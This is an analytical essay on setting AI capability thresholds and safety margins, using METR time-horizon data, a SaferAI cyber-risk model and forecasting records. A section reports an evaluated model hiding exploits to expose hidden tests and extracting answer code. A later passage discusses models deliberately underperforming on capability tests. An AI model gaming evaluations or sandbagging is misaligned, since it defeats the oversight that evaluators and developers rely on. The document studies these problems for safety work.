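A wide margin produces a lot of false alarms. A model measured right at the 8.5-hour line has a 95% chance of still being below 40 hours at the next test. In a JCGM example, a manufacturer of electrical resistors uses a guard band to keep faulty ones from its customers. It rejects 16 of every 100, and seven of those are sound. A developer might accept a few needless delays, but after several it may start looking for reasons the rule doesn't apply. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing. They describe evaluators who dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close.

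This objection is serious, because a margin that people ignore gives no protection. But it treats capability thresholds too much like product inspections. A rejected resistor is a permanent loss, whereas a model series that triggers safeguards too early will usually need them later anyway. If growth continues at a doubling every four months, a model series at the 8.5-hour line reaches a true horizon of 40 hours about seven months later. Quarterly testing makes up to three of those months unavoidable, and the other four are due to uncertainty. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% brings the safeguards forward by about seven more weeks. That seems a modest burden for most safeguards, but a much larger one if the only available response is to stop work, or if progress stalls and the safeguards stay in place for years without being needed.

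The developer can also make its first response less burdensome. JCGM's guide describes a screening test for a banned growth hormone in farm animals, in which a high reading counts as suspect and leads to a second, confirmatory test. A developer could likewise respond to a score just over the action line with a longer test on new tasks. The longer test would have a smaller measurement error, which would raise the action line, so some models would then fall below it.

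The developer has to combine the two results rather than replace the first with the second, because otherwise they could repeat the test until it passes. Suppose the first test gives 14 hours and an equally precise, independent one gives 8. The second would pass on its own. The geometric mean of the two results is 10.6 hours, and because two tests are more precise than one, the action line rises to 9.8 hours. The combined result is still above the line, so the developer should still act.

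Different safeguards can also have different trigger points. Under the cost rule, a less costly measure is justified at a much lower exceedance probability than a more costly one. If missing the danger is 500 times as costly as extra monitoring but only 19 times as costly as delaying a release, monitoring should start at 5.1 hours and the delay at 8.5, provided each would prevent the loss. Staff would then see early alarms lead to small precautions, so they would have less reason to resist when the rule later required a large one.

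## A case with published data: time horizons and a 40-hour threshold

The running example's inputs were invented, but its 40-hour threshold appears in METR's example framework, as a tier for models that could automate AI research. METR also publishes measured time horizons that a developer could compare with this threshold.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The human time for a task is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its quality checks.

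It then runs the AI model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It uses the results to estimate the 50% horizon and its interval, with the success curve and three-level bootstrap described earlier.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs per task would therefore narrow the interval only a little, so METR needs more tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). That tightened the intervals for recent models, but 31 is still a small sample of the long tasks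 that matter for a 40-hour threshold.

### What the 40-hour tier refers to

In METR's draft, a model reaches the AI research tier if it can succeed half the time on "realistic machine learning projects" that take experts at least 40 hours. METR offers the tier as an illustration, and developers may define different ones.

The tasks in the horizon suite are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a computer, and many are about software or security, so they are not realistic machine learning projects. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that METR's chart greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is growing. His data are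 closer to what the tier describes, though they include little or nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

A model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite would therefore probably fall short of the tier. The calculation below first treats reaching that horizon as equivalent to reaching the tier, then shows how much this assumption affects the result.

### Claude Mythos Preview against 40 hours

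In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is lopsided, since the upper end is 1.78 doublings above 16 hours and the lower end only 0.91 below. A lognormal distribution with a median of 16 hours can match both ends if it has a different standard deviation on each side:

upper s.d. = log2(55 / 16) / 1.96 = 0.91

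lower s.d. = log2(16 / 8.5) / 1.96 = 0.47

In a simulation, the analyst draws a standard normal number, multiplies it by 0.91 if it is positive or 0.47 if it is negative, and adds the result to log2 16, which is 4.

The 40-hour threshold is log2(40/16), or 1.32, doublings above the 16-hour median. That is 1.45 upper standard deviations, so the probability that the model is already over 40 hours is about 7%. If horizons double every four months, as in the running example, three months of growth adds 0.75 doublings. That leaves 0.57 doublings, or 0.63 upper standard deviations, and raises the probability to 26%.

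A developer that averaged the two standard deviations would have got 3% instead of 7%. It would have concluded that the model was within a 5% limit on the day of the test, but only because averaging had shortened the long upper tail.

METR's January release also gave doubling times that depend on which models the trend includes:

| Doubling time | Models included | Exceedance after 3 months | After 6 months |
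|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 37% | 94% |
| 4 months | (running example) | 26% | 65% |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 25% | 56% |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 17% | 33% |

METR calculated its three figures before its correction of March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons and so probably lengthened the doubling times slightly.

Over three months, the choice of trend changes the probability by a factor of about two, and every row is well above 5%. Over six months, it determines whether the model's successor is probably below the threshold or almost certainly above it. The longer period may be the relevant one, because METR's draft requires a full assessment of the most capable models on the market at least every six months. The draft also calls for some safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop sophisticated state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights, before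 the developer begins work on a model that will reach the tier. To meet that requirement, a developer has to forecast across the whole period of development, not just to the next test.

### What the interval leaves out

METR's bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in those times, which made the intervals 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

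Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis because, as with METR's faulty tasks, the errors mostly shift all the horizons together. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the trend would be affected too.

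This table applies these corrections to Mythos Preview one at a time, along with two others:

| Change to the calculation | Exceedance at once | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 26% |
| Interval 14% wider | 10% | 29% |
| Horizon 28% to 47% higher | 14% to 20% | 41% to 49% |
| Elicitation factor from the running example | 19% | 49% |
| Human times wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 0.3% or 45% | 3% or 91% |
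| Tier reached only at 80 hours on METR's suite | 0.5% | 4% |

Correcting for failed attempts and better elicitation brings the model closer to the threshold. Correcting for the difference between the suite and real projects takes it further away, as does correcting METR's human times, which it thinks are probably too long because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does equivalent work every day.

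There is no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The last row matters most for the decision because a conversion factor of two is enough to bring the three-month figure back under 5%, but nobody has measured that factor for this tier. A developer that adopted the 40-hour tier would do well to run its model on a few real machine learning projects before trying to estimate the horizon more precisely.

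### When the model cheats

For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the largest uncertainty came from a scoring rule. METR (2026) evaluated the model before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

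METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures. It also calculated the results of discarding them and of counting them as successes. The last two columns use the same method as for Mythos Preview, with a four-month doubling time.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Exceedance at once | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.5% | 12% |
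| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 75% | 90% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – | – | – |

Under the standard rule, the 95% interval spans a factor of eight. Switching from failure to success multiplies the central estimate by at least 24. Even the milder change, from failure to discarding, multiplies it by 6.3, putting it well above the top of the original interval. A developer that quoted "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would leave out the largest source of doubt, which the bootstrap doesn't capture.

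Each rule assumes something about what the model could have done honestly, so the choice can't be left to convention. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model would otherwise have failed. This sensibly stops models from earning credit for exploits, but it isn't cautious for a safety threshold, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of those runs. Counting the run as a success assumes that finding the answer key is as good as doing the work, which is clearly wrong for a tier about research projects, though it might be less wrong for one about hacking. Discarding the run assumes that the model would have done about as well on that task as on others of similar length. It also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

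A developer could assign probabilities to the rules and mix the results, as with experts who disagree. If it considered only the failure and discarding rules, it would have to give the failure rule a probability of at least about 96.5% to keep the combined exceedance probability within 5%, even before allowing for any growth.

This uncertainty is epistemic, so evaluators can reduce it by repairing the exploitable tasks and running them again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Until evaluators fix the tasks, more runs on them won't reduce the uncertainty much.

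METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, though it means the time horizon had little influence on the conclusion.

Cheating probably affects the results more than it used to. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, gives the earlier GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count, a factor of only 2.3. If those figures are right, the effect of the scoring rule grew about tenfold between the two models.

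### Past the end of the ruler

METR warned in May, when it added Mythos Preview to its chart, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model with a two-hour horizon mostly passes the suite's many shorter tasks and mostly fails its many longer ones, so the curve's 50% point has data on both sides. But if a model passes most of even the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and its estimated position depends on how steeply the curve is assumed to keep falling.

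Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, a model solves 70% of the 30 tasks of that length, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. (These numbers are invented.) The log-odds at 70% are 0.85, so the curve reaches 50% after another 0.85/0.6, or 1.4, doublings, which puts the 50% time horizon at about 43 hours. But the standard error on 30 tasks is about 8 percentage points. The horizon would be 28 hours if the true success rate were 62%, and 69 hours if it were 78%. Changing the slope from 0.6 to 0.8 would also lower the 43-hour estimate to 33 hours. These estimates fall on both sides of a 40-hour threshold, and the suite has no tasks long enough to show which side the model is on.

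The 7% and 26% figures for Mythos Preview therefore depend on a median of 16 hours, but METR reported "at least" 16. If the median were 24 hours with the same relative spread, the figures would be 21% and 51%. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours, to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It also cites Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. By the Bayesian rule for short tests, two successes in three attempts give a 69% chance that the true success rate is above one half. Three tasks chosen by the developer are weak evidence, but they test performance beyond the 40-hour threshold, and the resulting 69% is far above 7%.

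Once a model is past the range of a test, the developer doesn't know how far it is from the threshold and can't compute a margin from that test. Wider error bars don't solve this, because the developer has no data for deciding how wide to make them.

The test can still be useful if the action line is within its range. Assuming Mythos Preview's relative spread, three months between tests, a 5% limit and a four-month doubling time, the percentile rule puts the line at 8.4 hours. With METR's own doubling times, the line is between 7.0 and 10.3 hours. Using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's narrower interval would raise the 8.4 hours to about 12.5. METR's suite could measure horizons of all these lengths. On this calculation, a developer with a 40-hour threshold should have acted at about the time of Opus 4.6, and wouldn't need Mythos Preview's exact horizon to see that the newer model was over the line.

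The range of the test also affects where it makes sense to put a threshold. In METR's August 2025 draft, the threshold for the same tier was eight hours. The fitted distribution gives Mythos Preview a 98% chance of exceeding that threshold, without extrapolation. Eight hours may have been too low. But a developer that raises its threshold beyond the range its tests can measure should expect to lose the ability to show that a model is below it.

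### Longer tasks and other evidence

Evaluators can extend the range by adding longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Those tasks would still be shorter than the 40-hour threshold. To get data above it, METR might want tasks of around 80 hours, and timing 50 of those the same way would take 8,000 hours.

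METR extended its suite in November 2026 and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Realistic machine learning projects presumably require a lot of this kind of judgement, so these results support the view that a horizon on automatically scored tasks overstates how close a model is to the tier.

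The tier's other criterion, a two-fold speed-up of researchers, can be assessed without a time horizon. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on this question. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, which would mean that the AI contributed a factor of roughly 1.8.

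Researchers who work twice as fast probably don't double the overall pace, so speeding up that pace by a factor of 1.8 may be enough to meet the draft's criterion. Anthropic may well have reached the tier this way, even though models still fall short on open-ended work.

Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Even so, a developer that acts whenever it can't rule out having reached a threshold would have to act on a range of 1.3 to 3.

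## A case with published data: risk models for AI-assisted cyber attacks

METR's draft framework sets its threshold at 40 hours without calculating how much harm a 40-hour model would do. A causal risk model could estimate that harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the first attempts to build such a model with numbers. It applies Murray and colleagues' method to cybercrime, sabotage and espionage.

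### Nine scenarios and four factors

Murray and colleagues measure harm as economic loss in dollars per year. They sorted attacks by attacker, victim and type of attack, which gave 560 possible combinations. They narrowed these to nine scenarios that are realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to become easier with AI. The scenarios range from amateurs diverting company payments, through ransomware gangs, to state hackers sabotaging power grids or stealing weapons designs. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger victims.

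Each scenario uses the earlier formula for misuse, with the number of attempts split in two:

harm per year = N × a × p × L

Here N is the number of attacking groups and a is the number of attempts each group makes per year. Separating them matters because AI could bring in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. The success probability p is still a product with one factor for each stage of the attack, and L is still the loss per success.

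The team first estimated the harm without useful AI, using incident reports, police figures and industry surveys. For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, they assumed ten groups each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per successful attack, which comes to $102 million a year. Data for such figures are poor because attackers publish little and victims often don't report attacks.

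### From a benchmark to the four factors

To account for AI, the team looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that outside researchers reported for a reward. The indicator is the hardest task an AI model can solve. Neither benchmark tests skills such as negotiating a ransom, although some of the factors depend on such skills.

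A *Bayesian network* connects the indicator to the harm. It is a diagram in which arrows join quantities, and each quantity has a probability distribution that depends only on the quantities whose arrows point to it. Here arrows run from the benchmark results to the number of groups, the attempts, the stages of the attack and the loss, and from those to the total harm. When the analyst changes the benchmark result, all the factors can change together, which captures only some of the dependence between them. For example, a higher chance of success would probably attract more groups, and the network has no arrow for that.

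The network also accepts a distribution over benchmark results instead of a single result, so a developer could include measurement error and the elicitation gap. In their published results, Murray and colleagues treat each benchmark result as exact. They expect that under-elicitation would have a larger effect than any other parameter if the network included it, because it would lower the estimated risk in all the scenarios at once.

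Entering even a single benchmark result into the network takes some judgement. The best system on BountyBench at the time, built on OpenAI's o3, had solved five tasks, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The network's input is a single task, chosen so that the model can solve it and everything easier. To choose it, the team added up the five ranks, which gives 113, and found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 is 105, they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This is a reasonable compromise, but counting the solved tasks would have given 5, and taking the hardest one would have given 41.

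### Sampling one expert at a time

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of benchmark difficulty. They gave two rounds of estimates, with an online workshop in between.

To scale up the estimation, the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) made estimates for all nine scenarios, again playing the role of five different experts. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

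The simulation holds the benchmark results fixed. For each draw, it picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and samples every factor from that expert's fitted distributions. The draws (100,000 for the language-model estimates) together form a mixture of all the experts' views.

Taking all the factors in a draw from one expert makes a large difference when experts are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Suppose one of two experts puts each of the four factors three times as high as the other does, so the pessimist's total is 81 times the optimist's. If each draw comes from one expert, half the draws have the high total, and the average is 41 times the optimist's total. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, only one draw in 16 would have the high total, and the average would be 16 times the optimist's.

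The experts' ranges concern averages, so the 95th percentile of the results is a high estimate of average harm, not the harm in a one-in-twenty bad year. Modelling year-to-year variation would require the two-loop simulation described earlier, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension.

### How wide the results are

The appendix to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* has full figures for ransomware against smaller firms, based on the language model's estimates:

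| Harm per year | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $8.8 million | $30 million |
| Most likely value | $103 million | $196 million |
| 95th percentile | $1.75 billion | $2.9 billion |

For 2025 AI, the upper end of the 90% interval is about 200 times the lower end. As AI improves, the interval gets wider in dollars, even though the ratio between its ends falls to about 96. The researchers report the same widening in dollars for almost all the scenarios.

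The $103 million is not directly comparable with the $102 million estimated without AI, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, which for skewed distributions differs from the most likely value of the product. The researchers instead compare means, which are higher with 2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios.

To find out which factors cause the uncertainty, they used *Borgonovo's delta*. For a factor X and a total harm Y, it is

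δ = ½ × the average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X = x)| dy

where f is the probability density of Y. The index measures how much the whole distribution of harm changes, on average, when the analyst learns X. It is 0 if learning X changes nothing. Unlike a Sobol index, it doesn't depend on the variance, which a few enormous losses can dominate. The team presents the indices as a chart and concludes that all four factors contribute similarly, since no single one explains the total.

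The ranges in the appendix allow a rough check for the one scenario. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, each factor's share of the variance in log harm is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its range.

| Factor | 90% interval, AI of 2025 | Share | 90% interval, both benchmarks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 3.7 to 58 | 27% | 5.1 to 64 | 31% |
| Attempts per group | 71 to 588 | 16% | 72 to 712 | 26% |
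| Success probability | 0.4% to 15% | 45% | 1.3% to 18% | 33% |
| Loss per success (recovery cost) | $0.28 million to $1.8 million | 13% | $0.38 million to $1.5 million | 10% |

Combining the four ranges this way gives total spreads of about 200 and 91, close to the published 200 and 96, so the approximation seems sound. No factor dominates, though the success probability contributes most and the loss per success contributes least. The share for losses is probably too low, because the estimates are of average losses and can easily miss rare, enormous ones.

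### Where the estimators disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The researchers point out that this could simply be because a probability can't go above 1. The overall chance of success is still uncertain, with the widest range in the table, because moderate doubt about each stage adds up over a whole attack.

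As AI improves, the growing disagreement makes the upper percentiles of harm rise faster than the best guess, so a threshold based on an upper percentile is reached earlier than one based on the best guess.

The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they take the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty.

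The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases less than a tenth of the human one. The answers from its five simulated experts also varied less than the humans' answers did, and they were less uncertain, especially for the most capable AI.

In two scenarios, the language model's estimates implied that the AI of 2025 *reduced* the harm. Part of its stated reasoning was that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But it also tended to replace the wide, skewed ranges of the no-AI estimates with narrow, symmetric ones. Removing a long upper tail lowers the mean, so this overconfidence lowers the estimated risk. A developer that based a threshold on such estimates would set it too high, because both the low central values and the thin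 tails make a capable model look safer. For eight of the nine scenarios, there are no human estimates with AI to compare with the language model's.

### From a tolerable harm to a capability threshold

A risk model like this can set a capability threshold in four steps:

1. Choose the added harm per year that is tolerable, and the part of it that one scenario may use up.
2. Simulate the harm with and without AI at several benchmark scores, and subtract one from the other within each draw.
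3. Find the score at which a chosen percentile of the added harm reaches the limit. This is the threshold T.
4. Subtract a margin to get the action line.

Murray and colleagues outline a similar procedure. Their example of a claim it could support is that, above a certain score, one can be 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. That would suit a regulator that has to prove a model is dangerous. A developer setting a safety threshold needs the opposite claim, that below a certain score it can be 95% confident the damage stays under the limit. The score that supports this claim is much lower.

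How much harm to tolerate is a value judgement that other industries have also had to make. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed tying Anthropic's safety levels to the limits those industries set for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths. In a survey it cites, the maximum tolerable frequency ranges from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The paper tentatively suggested a limit in this range for ASL-4, then Anthropic's highest planned level, and a limit a hundred times lower for ASL-3. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million, so whoever picks a limit still has to make most of the judgement.

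Anderson-Samways and colleagues also argued for an absolute limit on the added risk. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse was relative, since a model would reach it when the risk from AI in some area equalled the risk without AI. A relative threshold allows more added harm in areas that are already dangerous. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite research suggesting that the risk of a biological catastrophe without AI may be about one in 100 a year, which is a hundred times the highest limit in the survey. Developers can also choose among very different estimates of the existing risk.

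The invented hacking benchmark's threshold of 60% had no justification, so it can serve as an example. Suppose a regulator tolerates $10 billion a year of added harm from AI-assisted cybercrime, about 2% of Anterola and colleagues' estimate of worldwide damage. It judges that one scenario accounts for a tenth of the problem, so the limit for that scenario is $1 billion. In the simulation, the median added harm is $100 million at a true score of 60% and doubles with every 10 points. The uncertainty has a standard deviation of two doublings, similar to the published results, so the 95th percentile is about ten times the median.

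| True score | Median added harm | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $25 million | $240 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $490 million |
| 60% | $100 million | $980 million |
| 70% | $200 million | $2.0 billion |
| 80% | $400 million | $3.9 billion |

The 95th percentile reaches $1 billion at a score of about 60%, so T is 60%. T would be 68% with the 90th percentile, 47% with the 99th, and 93% with the median. If the scenario represented a twentieth of the problem instead of a tenth, its limit would be $500 million and T would be 50%.

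The same table shows how much of the added harm safeguards need to prevent, which a developer can't work out from a threshold set without a risk model. The simulation assumes, as the SaferAI team did, that attackers have full use of the model. A developer that wanted to release a model with a true score of 80% would need safeguards that prevent about three quarters of the added harm.

If the developer simulates the score and the harm together and acts when the probability of more than $1 billion of harm reaches 5%, the action line is at about 52%. Subtracting the 15-point margin calculated at the start for a 5% limit from T would put the line lower, at about 45%. The probability of more than $1 billion of harm there is only about 2%, because T already allows for harm at its 95th percentile and the margin then allows for a score at its 95th percentile as well.

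In the combined simulation, the expected elicitation gap and growth still account for seven points of the margin, but uncertainty about the score accounts for only one point. The uncertainty about harm is so large that a more precise test would barely raise the line. Halving that uncertainty would raise the line from 52% to 68%. A developer can do this calculation only if whoever sets the threshold publishes the distribution of harm the threshold is based on.

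### Numbers to argue about

The SaferAI team calls its exact numbers illustrative and does not recommend using them for decisions, partly because it considers using language models as estimators still experimental. Its scenario of ransomware against smaller firms shows how such a decision could go badly wrong. If the limit on total harm is $1 billion, the 95th percentile estimate was already over the limit with the AI of 2025, but the most likely value stays at a fifth of the limit even if AI solves both benchmarks. The threshold has therefore either already been crossed or lies beyond what the benchmarks can measure, depending on which estimate is used.

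The researchers published the numbers anyway because specific figures let experts find out exactly where they disagree. In the workshop, for example, some experts thought AI wouldn't add many new ransomware gangs, because new gangs lack reputation and criminal contacts more than technical skill. Others expected new gangs to manage without those contacts. This disagreement is worth resolving because the number of groups accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in the rough calculation above. Nobody could have known how much it mattered if the experts had only said that AI would "significantly" increase ransomware.

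Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders have to review it. Smaller rises would be hard to detect. In the surveys the team used, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another, and swings that large would hide the doubling implied by the most likely values in this scenario. Murray and colleagues do think one of their models predicts a large enough increase in ransomware attacks per group for security firms to notice. The language model's estimates for smaller firms are harder to test because the most likely number of attempts per group rises only from 215 to 250 a year.

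The team considers its results more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. That is probably right for the human estimates but less clear for the language model's, because the overconfidence that made AI appear to reduce harm in two of the nine scenarios also distorts any ranking of them. A safer use for now would be to run the method in reverse. A developer that already has a threshold could have human experts estimate the harm at that level and publish the range. Even a range spanning a factor of 100 would show whether the developer is tolerating millions of dollars of harm a year or hundreds of billions.

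## When the predictive model itself is wrong

The cyber risk model and the running example have the same weakness. A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs to a predictive model but not its formula. In every draw of the running example, the horizon therefore grows at a steady rate until the next test. None of the 10,000 draws includes a sudden jump, such as a new training method tripling the horizon overnight. An error that comes from the form of the predictive model is called *structural error*, and no distribution over the model's inputs captures it.

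Drawing more samples doesn't correct a wrong model, and neither does sensitivity analysis, which only divides the variance among inputs already in the formula. Error bars can also leave out the model's error. For example, METR's bootstrap fits a straight line to the log-odds of success in every resample. When Nguyen and Fithian let that line bend, the time horizons of some early AI models moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The bent line also predicted results on held-out task families better on all twelve scores they calculated.

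Developers can sometimes detect structural error in the data. A simple horizon model treats repeated runs on a task as independent, given the task's length. If that were right, an AI model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. A developer can make similar checks by working out what its predictive model implies besides the result it wants, and comparing those implications with the data.

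### Where structural error comes from

A trend can speed up or slow down. Ge and colleagues, who fitted a plateau to METR's data, also built a model in which the time horizon is the product of the base model's own ability and the ability it gains from being trained to reason. Each ability follows an S-curve. Growth looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off when the last one flattens, and it ends when the breakthroughs stop. This model's projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off. Until then, a developer couldn't have chosen between the two models by comparing their predictions with new results, even though their projections for 2028 are very different.

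A benchmark can also run out of hard tasks. The longest task in AISI's narrow hacking suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Capability can then keep growing without changing the score. AISI expects that simulated networks without defences will also become so easy that they can't distinguish between the most capable models.

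Other indicators keep changing but stop tracking the capability. Time horizons are useful because the time a software task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI. For a set of video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak relationship between the two. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should hold for software tasks longer than the current ones, which take humans up to about 30 hours. If 40-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than 16-hour tasks, as 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from 16 to 40 hours. A developer who assumed that time horizons double every four months would have expected that increase to take more than five months.

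An indicator can overstate or understate a model's capability. When developers train for a benchmark, its scores may rise faster than the underlying ability, so the developer acts too early. A scoring rule that counts every cheating run as a failure can cause the opposite, dangerous error, in which the indicator understates the ability and the developer acts too late.

A model might also recognise a test for a dangerous skill and deliberately do badly, a possibility Barnett and Thiergart raise for AI systems with goals of their own. Ordinary measurement error partly averages out over many tasks, but deliberate underperformance would lower scores across the whole test, perhaps further for more capable models. The running example draws the elicitation factor independently of the model's ability, so it can't represent an effect that grows with ability. Fine-tuning may bring out the hidden skill,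 but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it needs examples of good performance, which people can't supply for skills no human has.

### How forecasts have failed

AISI's estimate of how fast models were improving at hacking tasks went out of date within months. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

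Leaving out each AI model in turn gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the 4.7-month figure doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. But this checks only how well the past results determine the fitted line, not whether the next models will follow it. AISI describes the curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

Experts have also underestimated progress. In a survey at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The institute cautions that the problem set changes, so scores on later sets could be lower, but its forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or more.

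A reader commented that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 15% to 58%, so the 14% forecast was too low, but perhaps by much less than 19 percentage points.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a broader set of forecasts. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

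| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The 20-point error on Cybench is larger than the 15-point margin in the invented hacking example, though these forecasts covered about a year instead of one testing interval. Some forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible average. They seem to have extrapolated without considering the test's maximum score.

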